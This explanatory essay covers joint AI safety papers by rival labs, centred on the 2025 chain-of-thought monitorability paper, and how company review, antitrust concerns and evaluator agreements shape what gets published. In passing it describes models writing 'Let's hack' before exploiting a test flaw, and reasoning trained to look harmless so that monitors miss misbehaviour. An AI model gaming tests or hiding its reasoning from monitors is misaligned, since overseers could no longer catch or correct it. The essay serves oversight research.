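# Company approval and personal-capacity authorship in AI safety papers written across rival labs

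## Joint safety papers by employees of rival AI companies

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) proposed that AI developers supervise their systems partly by reading what the systems write before they answer. Twenty-six of its forty-one authors worked for companies, among them Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable models. This makes it a cross-lab paper, meaning one whose authors work for two or more competing AI developers, often with academics, nonprofit staff or government researchers. It is also a position paper, since it argues for a view and recommends action but reports no new experiments.

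### The argument about chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers first obtained it by asking models to work through problems in steps, which improved their answers. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. In the basic form of that training, the developer rewards correct final answers and does not score the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things the developer would penalise in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. An automated monitor can flag the plan, and the developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Monitorability is how far the written reasoning lets an observer notice misbehaviour. Researchers have no settled way to measure it. They can have a second model judge whether the reasoning is clear, or alter a step and see whether the answer changes.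 The most direct method is to put a model in a test environment and measure how much of its misbehaviour a monitor catches.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be informative. The first is the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer processes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it down as text and then processes that text. Any sufficiently long series of steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which people can usually read because models learn to write from human language. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even on tasks that don't require it, and researchers have caught them writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a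 test.

The difference matters because a change in training can remove a habit, while the limit on unwritten reasoning lasts as long as developers keep the architecture. Nobody knows how much of the monitorability seen so far depends on each. The limit doesn't protect against harmful acts that take little reasoning, and it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, which may leave out the incriminating part.

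The authors call the opportunity fragile and describe four ways to lose it. Much longer training on final answers alone could let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Scoring the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Pressure on the answers could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning. Developers could also adopt architectures that can reason at length without needing to write it down.

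The authors make three recommendations to developers. First, developers should create effective evaluations of monitorability and converge on standard ones. Second, once credible evaluations exist, developers should run them periodically and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Third, they should weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model, or might accept a small loss in return for a large gain in good behaviour. The authors take no position on whether companies should show users the chain of thought. Users could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassment might then train the reasoning to look harmless.

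### Who the authors were

Google DeepMind employed eleven of the authors, OpenAI six and Anthropic five. Meta, Amazon, the data and evaluation company Scale AI and the start-up Magic employed one each. Six more worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The remaining nine came from universities and independent research groups: two each from Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and one each from METR, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Futures Project, Truthful AI (jointly with Berkeley) and the University of Montreal.

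The title page lists Tomek Korbak of the UK institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research as equal first authors. The three equal senior authors come from the companies with the most authors on the paper: Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. The other thirty-six authors are listed alphabetically, so a reader cannot tell which of them drafted parts of the paper and which only read it and agreed with it.

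In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given on 30 November 2025, Korbak (2025) said that he wrote the paper with Balesni and that the three senior authors advised them. Both writers therefore worked outside the companies to which they addressed their recommendations. Korbak had moved to OpenAI by the time of the talk, which shows how quickly the affiliation in a byline can become outdated in this field.

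Four other people are listed as "expert endorsers", who support the paper by name but do not share its authors' responsibility for the text. Samuel Bowman worked at Anthropic, which already had five authors on the paper, and Geoffrey Hinton worked at the University of Toronto. John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence widened the range of AI companies whose people publicly supported the argument, since neither company had an author on the paper.

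### Four kinds of document

Cross-lab papers are easy to confuse with other documents that carry the names of several companies. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who wrote the text and whether a reader can check its claims without trusting the people behind it.

A joint experimental paper mainly reports tests. A study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI would have qualified if they had run it with staff of a rival company. As Korbak summarised the result in his talk, using a chain-of-thought monitor to assign rewards during training compromises monitorability. Other researchers with access to a similar model can repeat such a test, and whether the result holds does not depend on who employs the people who first obtained it.

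A joint position paper relies more on judgement. Its authors cite experiments, but no experiment can settle whether a developer should give up some performance to keep reasoning readable. This is partly why readers look at the authors' names. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a newer example, addressed to governments. Its twenty-two authors argue that AI systems may soon do most of the work of AI research, and that this could compress years of progress into months. They want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting by AI companies, independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period.

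That paper appeared on 28 September 2026. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*), as well as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Senior people at three competing companies thus coauthored a list of possible legal duties for their own employers. As with the 2025 paper, the lead author, Alan Chan, worked elsewhere, as a research fellow at the think tank GovAI.

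Some joint texts are borderline cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda that lists as contributors staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Huawei, along with people from the British, Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office. "Contributor" is a looser term than "author" and can include someone who supplied a paragraph or commented on a draft. That person may not accept every priority in the agenda.

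The organisers of an open statement finalise a short text before collecting signatures. Signatories usually have no part in writing it and cannot change it. The text has to be brief enough for many people to accept in full, and its influence depends mostly on how many people sign and who they are. Endorsers also put their names to a text written by others, but that text is a full paper with its arguments and limitations.

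The last kind is a document that companies issue in their own names. A system card is the clearest example, since the developer publishes it and answers for its contents. Joint versions are rarer, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief dated 27 January 2026, comes close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published it under its own name, with no individual authors. Much of the advice matches that of Korbak and colleagues, whom the brief cites. It is more definite on two points, recommending that, other things being equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning. Readers cannot dismiss that advice as the opinion of a few researchers, but the brief does not commit any member company to act on it.

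| Document | Who writes it | Whose name is on it | What a reader mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint experimental paper | Researchers at several organisations | The authors | Methods and results |
| Joint position paper | A few drafters, with comments from the other authors | The authors, sometimes with endorsers | Arguments and the authors' judgement |
| Statement open to signature | The organisers | The signatories | The number and standing of the signatories |
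| Document in companies' own names | Company or industry-body staff | The companies or their joint body | The issuing organisation |

### From first draft to release

Korbak and colleagues do not describe how their employers handled the draft, and procedures differ between companies. Still, a joint position paper normally needs approval from the same kinds of people at each company, any of whom can reject it.

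1. One or two researchers write a first text and send it to the people they would like as coauthors. Anyone who receives it can decline, or agree only if a passage changes. Someone who likes the conclusion but does not want to answer for every sentence may offer to endorse it instead.

2. A company researcher who wants to join then speaks to a manager. The manager can refuse the working time, object to the subject or ask that the researcher take part without naming the company.

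3. The draft goes to company reviewers for publication approval, meaning a review before release by people who can comment on a text, change it, delay it or block it. Each company reviews for itself. With authors at seven companies, as in July 2025, there may be seven such reviews, and a government institute has its own reasons to check what its staff publish.

4. Requested changes come back to the first authors, who have to put them to everybody else. The other authors can reject a change. The researcher whose employer asked for it must then persuade the reviewers to drop the request, find wording that both sides accept, or leave the paper.

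5. Every author confirms the final text, which is the last easy moment to withdraw. The first authors then post it online as a preprint. If they also want it in a journal or at a conference, editors and referees can turn it down.

The steps rarely happen in a simple sequence. A sentence that satisfies one company's reviewers may trouble another's, and a company that approved the third version has not necessarily approved the fifth. If the first authors want to keep every co-author, they have to wait for the slowest reviewer before releasing the paper.

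These refusals also differ in what they can block. A manager or company reviewer has authority over the company's employees and confidential information. Google DeepMind could have kept its eleven researchers off the July 2025 paper, but it had no general power to stop a government researcher and an Apollo researcher from publishing the argument without them. (A contract with a company may separately limit what an outside author can publish.) For a position paper, a company's bargaining power therefore comes mainly from its ability to withhold its employees' names. Losing eleven authors, including a senior author, would have greatly weakened the paper's claim to represent researchers across the industry, so the drafters had a strong reason to accommodate a reviewer who could not forbid the text. A company has more power over an experimental paper that depends on its unreleased model, because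 it can also withhold the results.

Author and employer names also affect how these papers are presented after release. Nolan (2025) named three employers in the headline *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn they …*, although a footnote in the paper by Korbak and colleagues attributes the views to the individual authors. The UK AI Security Institute lists the paper among its own research publications, and Scale AI, which employed one of the forty-one authors, has it on its research site. At a Washington briefing, Chan told reporters, referring to AI companies, that "we can't trust them completely" to report on the safety of their models. Gioino introduced Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning as coauthors of the 2026 paper with Pachocki and Clark. Neither Pachocki nor Clark made the remark, but their names appear close to it.

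Joint papers raise the questions of what employees of rival AI companies can say once each employer has had a chance to object, and on whose behalf they say it.

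## What companies check before their researchers may publish

AI companies' employment contracts usually make researchers' work the company's property and forbid researchers to disclose confidential information, so they need permission to publish. They seek it through a process called publication approval. How tightly this process constrains a paper depends on what the reviewers may do with a draft and which objections they may raise.

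### What a reviewer can do to a draft

The weakest power a company can have over a paper is the right to be told about it before release. With a week's notice, for example, the company can prepare an answer for journalists and point out factual mistakes, but the authors decide what to do about them. A right to comment adds little, since the authors can still reject the comments. They lose control of the text once a reviewer can require changes. This power may be limited to redaction, the removal of particular passages, or it may let the reviewer insist on different wording, a softer tone or another conclusion.

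Unlike a required change, a delay leaves a paper's text intact, but it can still make the paper less useful. Developers replace their models every few months, so a late paper may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. A position paper can lose even more if legislators vote, or a company settles on an architecture, before it is published. Finally, a company can block publication altogether.

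These distinctions are clearer in a written policy than in practice. An outsider can ignore an optional comment, but an employee who ignores the same comment from a senior manager may be passed over for the next promotion. A reviewer with no deadline can block a paper simply by delaying it.

### Reasons for objecting

Companies can most easily justify restricting a paper when it would reveal a trade secret. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, and publication permanently ends that protection. A training method that took one company months of failed experiments may take a rival a week to copy from a clear description. Research managers usually catch these passages, because a lawyer may not know which details of a training run are valuable. Companies also check for inventions they may want to patent. In Europe, inventors who publish before filing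 an application generally lose the right to a patent, while US law gives them a year's grace. A patent lawyer therefore only needs publication delayed until the application is filed.

Company lawyers also check a draft for statements that a plaintiff could use against the company in court. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can generally introduce an employee's statement as evidence against the employer if it was about the employee's work and was made during their employment. An injured user who sues could therefore cite a safety paper's sentence about how often a model gives dangerous advice. The lawyers have a good case for cutting a legal conclusion that the authors aren't qualified to draw, but a much weaker one for cutting an accurate finding, because cutting it would keep customers from learning of a danger the company knows about.

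Concerns about reputation usually come from communications staff. They can argue that readers don't separate researchers from their employers, and the headline that introduced the July 2025 paper's authors by their companies' names supports this. A company that will share the blame for a careless sentence has some claim to see it first. But this objection has no natural limit, because almost any finding about a product's faults can embarrass its maker, and the objection grows stronger as the fault gets more serious.

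Policy staff, who deal with governments, check whether a paper conflicts with what the company is telling legislators. If an OpenAI lobbyist opposed the mandatory reporting that the company's chief scientist has asked policymakers to consider, a legislator could fairly ask which view was OpenAI's. So policy staff can reasonably want the authors to make clear that they speak for themselves. But if policy staff could also remove the recommendation from the paper, legislators would hear from the people who know the technology best only when those people agreed with their employers.

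Security and safety staff object to details that would help attackers. In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw to the maker and wait for a fix before publishing, and the same practice suits methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. But no fix can remove the danger from instructions for making a pathogen more harmful, so a reviewer may want those left out permanently.

A single passage can attract several of these objections. Suppose researchers find that their company's monitor consistently misses one kind of deception. If they publish this, an attacker could exploit the gap, a rival could work out how the monitor operates, and a journalist could write about it. A reviewer who is mainly worried about press coverage can cite the security risk instead, and people outside the company will find it hard to tell which concern led to the objection.

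### Google's two layers of review

Journalists have described Google's procedure in some detail because employees talked to them and shared internal documents. Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) that the company's standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Google added a second review for "sensitive topics" in 2020, starting in June according to three employees. It asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as the analysis of faces and emotions, or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list had dozens of entries, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

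Researchers needed the extra consultation before starting the research, not just before publishing the paper. It could therefore discourage projects before anyone wrote a draft, and a count of rejected papers would miss those projects. The requirement also depended on the subject, so a study of recommendation systems needed the consultation even if it contained no secrets. An internal page justified this by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues" increasingly often.

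A policy specialist might foresee how a police force could use a system that guesses people's ethnicity from photographs, when the researcher who builds it may not. But the same teams also had a say over research on the faults of Google's products. Reuters found at least three cases in which the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Such requests also came from outside the public relations team. A senior manager told researchers working on one study to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

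Margaret Mitchell, then a senior scientist at Google, told Reuters that there is a serious problem of censorship if the company stops qualified people from publishing for reasons that high-quality peer review would not recognise. This goes too far as a general rule, because somebody has to check for trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws, and scientific referees don't. The objection is much stronger in the reputational cases, where the reviewers were changing how the authors described the evidence.

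Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said in a statement that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review, because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". By Dean's count, Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in a year, out of more than 1,000 projects. That is evidence against Google suppressing the subject as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the published papers had lost passages during review. Review could also be slow even when it ended in approval. One employee described a "long-haul" that took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers.

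### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The best-known change was a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The embargo was meant to keep competitors from benefiting from the company's research, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

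The main concern had thus moved from awkward subjects to commercial advantage. An embargo suits that concern better than a ban, because most technical leads in AI are temporary. A method that gives a company an edge in January may be common knowledge by July, and its inventors can then publish it and take the credit. The scientists also said that the new approach made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. Delaying a paper of that kind mainly postpones the bad news, since the delay protects no trade secret. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

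Restrictions like these also have drawbacks for the company. Nolan cited figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, on hiring for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of those hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the lab's trouble attracting and keeping staff coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race, so the rules are probably one cause among several. The departures also make an embargo less effective, because people who leave remember which experiments failed even if they take no confidential documents. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

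Neither Reuters in 2020 nor the later coverage of DeepMind describes a quicker approval route for safety papers. Such a route might seem justified, because a company loses little when its rivals learn to supervise their models better, and a serious accident at one laboratory would hurt all of them. But some safety work seems to have faced extra obstacles. Google's list of sensitive topics included bias in its own services, and much safety research looks for the kind of product weaknesses that reportedly troubled DeepMind's reviewers.

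Korbak and colleagues gave reviewers an easier case because they relied on general reasoning and published results. They released the paper in July 2025, a little over three months after the Financial Times story, so Google DeepMind seems not to have imposed the six-month wait on its employees' part in it. The timing doesn't show whether the company made an exception for safety or saw nothing of strategic value in the text.

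All of this concerns Google. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft may have different people review papers, set different deadlines or trust their researchers more.

### Why joint work by rivals needs a competition lawyer

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition between them. These can be agreements about prices, output, quality or the timing of new products, and they needn't be in writing. If rivals tell each other their plans and then behave alike, a court may infer that they had an agreement.

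Researchers at three laboratories can argue in print that developers should keep models' reasoning readable without creating an agreement of this kind, because each company still decides for itself. The legal position changes if the companies promise each other not to release models whose reasoning people can't read. Such models might be cheaper or more capable, so the promise would limit how the companies compete. A safety motive might not make the promise lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for a professional rule against competitive bidding. American law is more lenient when competitors jointly ask the government to act, so the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which makes proposals for policymakers, carries less legal risk than a private agreement with the same content.

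Much of the risk in a cross-lab paper arises during drafting. For example, an author from one company might comment in a shared draft that a recommendation is unrealistic because the company's next model will no longer reason in readable text. Even if the comment is never published, a rival's employee has learned about an unreleased product. A lawyer can reduce the risk by telling employees to keep to published information and by keeping people who set prices or release dates out of the discussion. Keeping those people out is harder when the authors include a chief scientist or a cofounder.

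Antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI developers predate the current generation of models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose authors included employees of OpenAI, Google and Intel, asked how outsiders and competitors could check what AI developers claim about their own conduct. It included an appendix titled "Cooperation and Antitrust Laws". One of its guiding questions was how a developer could verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners", and it recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents, partly through collaborative channels. Either would require companies to learn a good deal about each other's operations, which could raise antitrust issues.

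Cotra (2026) wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity while working at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is so difficult, legally and socially, that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from what they publish. Researchers at one laboratory study another's papers and system cards to see how it trains or monitors its models, but often find too little detail to copy the method. Cotra adds that people have tried private exchanges of evidence between laboratories and found them very hard to run.

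Two of a company's reviewers may disagree about whether a paper should be public. A competition lawyer will generally consider a public paper safer than a private conversation between rivals, while a research manager guarding trade secrets will prefer the conversation because every competitor will see the paper. Both can most easily approve a public paper with few technical details, though other laboratories will also learn the least from it.

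### How review reaches authors outside the company

A company decides which outside researchers may see its unreleased models. An access agreement is a contract in which the company lets outsiders see an unreleased model or internal records, and they accept conditions on what they may publish.

Those conditions can still bind an outsider who joins a cross-lab paper. Suppose an evaluator learns under such an agreement that one company's newest model often leaves important steps out of its written reasoning, then joins a group drafting a paper on that subject. The evaluator can't include the finding without the company's permission, and may not even be free to tell the other authors why an optimistic sentence looks wrong. An author with agreements at four companies must keep four sets of secrets separate. Arguments based on public material avoid this problem.

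Approval terms have varied across METR's own contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, but no company could approve or reject this public report. METR sent each company a draft one week before the planned release and made minor edits in response to comments.

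Each company could also redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could withdraw at any point before it had approved the disclosure of any of its information, so a company that didn't like how the assessment was going could have left without readers ever knowing that it had taken part. All four stayed, but METR worked knowing that any of them might leave.

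METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it said that this affected which redactions it contested. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping a weak and marginal claim can be reasonable, but a list of a company's redactions will not show what the evaluator chose not to write.

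Redactions can be fairly minor. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato told a reader who had asked that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The missing extracts do matter for research on chain of thought, however, because readers need to see long stretches of a model's reasoning to judge whether it is informative.

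### The argument over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On 13 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

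The companies' main fear was that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. The fear is reasonable because few people have the skills for this work and several companies want them, so someone who has seen one laboratory's training methods could soon be working at another.

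Both companies also disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

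These replies fit the September promises only if "editorial control" means control over conclusions. In that sense, an evaluator is still independent if the company removes a number that would help a competitor, but not if the company must approve the whole report, even temporarily while the evaluator is new. A new evaluator may well misread an unfamiliar system, but the company could correct the mistake in a comment or a published reply without needing the right to withhold approval.

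Evaluators also worry about reviews in which a company removes only its secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information that labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, other companies can't learn from the details, outside scientists can't form their own view, and nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an obliging one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and notes that METR withheld its prompts and code from one investigation.

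Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not make all its safety information public, because some would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and report their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings, but it could still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decided for itself whether a passage fell into one of them.

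Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike METR, examiners have legal powers and don't need a bank's consent to be there, so the comparison is generous to Anthropic in that respect. But METR has more freedom to publish, because examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

Anthropic's formal powers did not reliably predict how much it cut. On 20 October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had written for METR under older terms. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained little that the company needed to protect.

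Two more METR texts followed on 5 November, after METR had received much deeper access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was one of them. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The published review included this second finding, which a company intent on controlling the verdict would have wanted removed.

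METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A reviewer worried about either market share or a dangerous race between laboratories would give that reason and redact the same lines.

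## How approval by several companies narrows one shared text

Several companies may review a cross-lab paper, and reviewers at each company can object to any sentence in the shared text. If the authors want to keep everyone on the byline, they can print only what every company accepts, so one company's objection is enough to exclude a sentence that the others like.

### What authors can do with a rejected sentence

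Suppose a draft says that developers should not release models whose reasoning people can't read, and one company won't let its employees sign it. The authors can cut the sentence, keep it and lose that company's authors, or soften it, perhaps by asking developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before a release. Readers will probably assume a softened sentence reflects the authors' own caution, and they can't tell when a sentence has been cut.

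The choice depends partly on whose names the paper would lose. The July 2025 paper had eleven authors from Google DeepMind, so its drafters had much more reason to give way to that company than to one with a single author.

### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, four companies review a paper, and each passes a strong sentence with probability 0.7 and a hedged version with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the chance that all four pass the strong sentence is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance that all four pass the hedged one is 0.95⁴, or 81%. At least one company therefore blocks the strong sentence about three times in four, even though each would pass it more often than not.

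| Companies reviewing | Strong sentence, independent decisions | Hedged sentence, independent decisions | Strong sentence, objections coincide completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 24% | 81% | 70% |
| 7 | 8% | 70% | 70% |

Decisions are independent when knowing one company's answer doesn't help you predict another's. This is roughly true if each has its own reason to object. For example, one is about to release a model with a new architecture, another is defending a lawsuit, and a third is lobbying against a bill. If all four legal departments see the same antitrust problem, they refuse together. In the extreme case, they all approve the sentence or all refuse it, and it gets through 70% of the time however many companies take part. Additional reviewers then add delay without narrowing the text any further.

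A sentence can also be less likely to pass than if the companies objected independently, because rivals' interests sometimes conflict. A sentence that suits a company with one kind of product may trouble a company with another. If each of four companies has a 30% chance of refusing the strong sentence, those chances add up to more than 100%, so some company will always object if the refusals overlap as little as possible. If each has a 5% chance of refusing the hedged sentence, the chances add up to only 20%. The hedged sentence therefore passes between 80% and 95% of the time however the companies' objections are related, while the strong one could pass anywhere from never to 70% of the time.

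The authors would submit the strong sentence first and fall back on the hedged one if failed attempts had no drawbacks. But each failure means another wait for the slowest reviewer and tries the reviewers' patience. If the companies decide independently, the authors would face about three failures for every success. If the companies' objections coincide completely, there would be only three failures for every seven successes, which makes trying much more attractive. Researchers who have been through several reviews learn which phrases cause trouble and may never write the strong sentence at all. The company can then truthfully say that it asked for no changes, because its reviewers had nothing to remove.

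The example leaves out bargaining. A reviewer might accept firm wording on tests in exchange for weaker wording on releases. An employee might also tell a reluctant reviewer that three rivals have already approved a sentence, which makes refusing it more awkward. Both would help keep some strong sentences in the paper.

### The request to "consider"

Approval by several companies would lead to hedged wording, but careful authors also hedge when they are unsure, and large groups hedge when they disagree. Several passages in the July 2025 paper on chain of thought could be hedged for any of these three reasons.

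Korbak and colleagues recommend in their abstract that developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitorability". A developer could follow this advice by discussing the matter at one meeting and then adopting an architecture that ends readable reasoning. Outsiders would have trouble showing that it had ignored the advice. Company lawyers would have little reason to object to this wording, but a ban on that architecture would probably have worried several of them.

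The authors also had a good scientific reason not to ask for more. They list as open questions how much training pressure a chain of thought can take before it stops being informative, and how monitorable a model must be before a developer can rely on monitoring. Without answers, they couldn't say where a prohibition should begin.

The authors may also have disagreed about training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, April 2025) describes a method in which a trusted overseer rewards a model for good reasoning and planning, and cites evidence that this can prevent some forms of multi-step cheating. In March, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that developers might have to accept some loss of performance to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Contributors to each of these papers also co-wrote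 the July paper. A researcher who wants to improve reasoning by rewarding it and one who wants to leave it alone can both ask developers to "consider" the effects.

The heading over the paper's recommendations is firmer than the abstract. In the heading, developers "should track" monitorability and treat it as a contributor to safety. Reviewers determined to weaken the advice would probably have objected to the heading too, so company caution is at best a partial explanation for the abstract's milder verb.

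### The conditions on the three recommendations

The first recommendation from Korbak and colleagues is to develop standard evaluations of monitorability. They address it to developers "as well as the broader research community" and set no deadline, so nobody could show that a particular company had failed to do its part. However, a deadline for a scientific result would have been rather arbitrary.

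The recommendation to publish results in system cards applies once "credible" evaluations exist. The authors don't say who decides that, so a reluctant developer could keep calling the available tests immature. The recommendation also lapses if the evaluations "demonstrably lack safety value" for the developer's purposes, though the word "demonstrably" means the developer has to prove this.

The authors say that developers should consider monitorability alongside other evidence when making training and release decisions, and every example they give uses the word "might". A developer "might consider whether to proceed" with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and would document the decision in a system card if it deployed the model. The example doesn't cover a model that the company builds but does not deploy.

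The wording is firmest about measurement and weakest about giving up performance. A cautious company would want it that way, since tests are cheap and abandoning an architecture could be very expensive. But an uncertain scientist would choose the same wording, because measuring is useful whatever the result, while the case for giving up performance depends on facts that nobody had in 2025.

The request to publish results is a better test of the two explanations. Publishing them carries little scientific risk, but a bad score can embarrass a company, and the authors asked for the methods and limitations too. Reviewers concerned mainly with reputation should have resisted this request more than the others. It stayed in the text, which is some evidence against the company-caution explanation, although the condition about credible evaluations weakens that evidence.

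The authors also defend their flexibility. In the paper's limitations, they warn that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought "in its current form" could get in the way of better safety methods. They find it "plausible, though far from clear" that training the reasoning itself could make models much better behaved. This argument would suit a company that dislikes commitments, but it may still be right. In his talk that November, Korbak said that most policy interventions in this area have "complex trade-offs". He named two ideas without significant downsides: developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions. The talk supports the scientific explanation because he didn't need seven companies to approve it, though by then he was working for one of them.

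A later paper from outside the companies offers another comparison. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that leading developers should regularly disclose five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
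- how well it matches the computation that the model performed;
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

This is plainer than the 2025 text and doesn't wait for credible evaluations. But Davies and Bearman were writing in November 2026, after OpenAI had reported a substantial drop in monitorability in one of its models. By then at least one developer had reported each indicator, so the condition that Korbak and colleagues set had arguably been met. Davies and Bearman also let developers choose the test, so that methods can improve and developers have less scope to game them. They describe disclosure as having the advantage of limiting only what developers report, not what they do. Independent authors therefore also chose some of the latitude found in the 2025 paper.

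### No recommendation on showing reasoning to users

Korbak and colleagues explain in print why they don't recommend for or against showing users the chain of thought. They fear that companies would train visible reasoning to look harmless, a concern that follows from the paper's main argument about training pressure. This explanation deserves considerable weight because it is specific and they would have had reason to believe it whoever employed them.

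That explanation doesn't fully account for the silence, though. If showing the reasoning creates dangerous pressure, the authors could have advised against showing it. They could also have recommended giving access only to qualified outsiders, as Davies and Bearman later did. That would let someone check the reasoning without exposing the company to every user's complaints.

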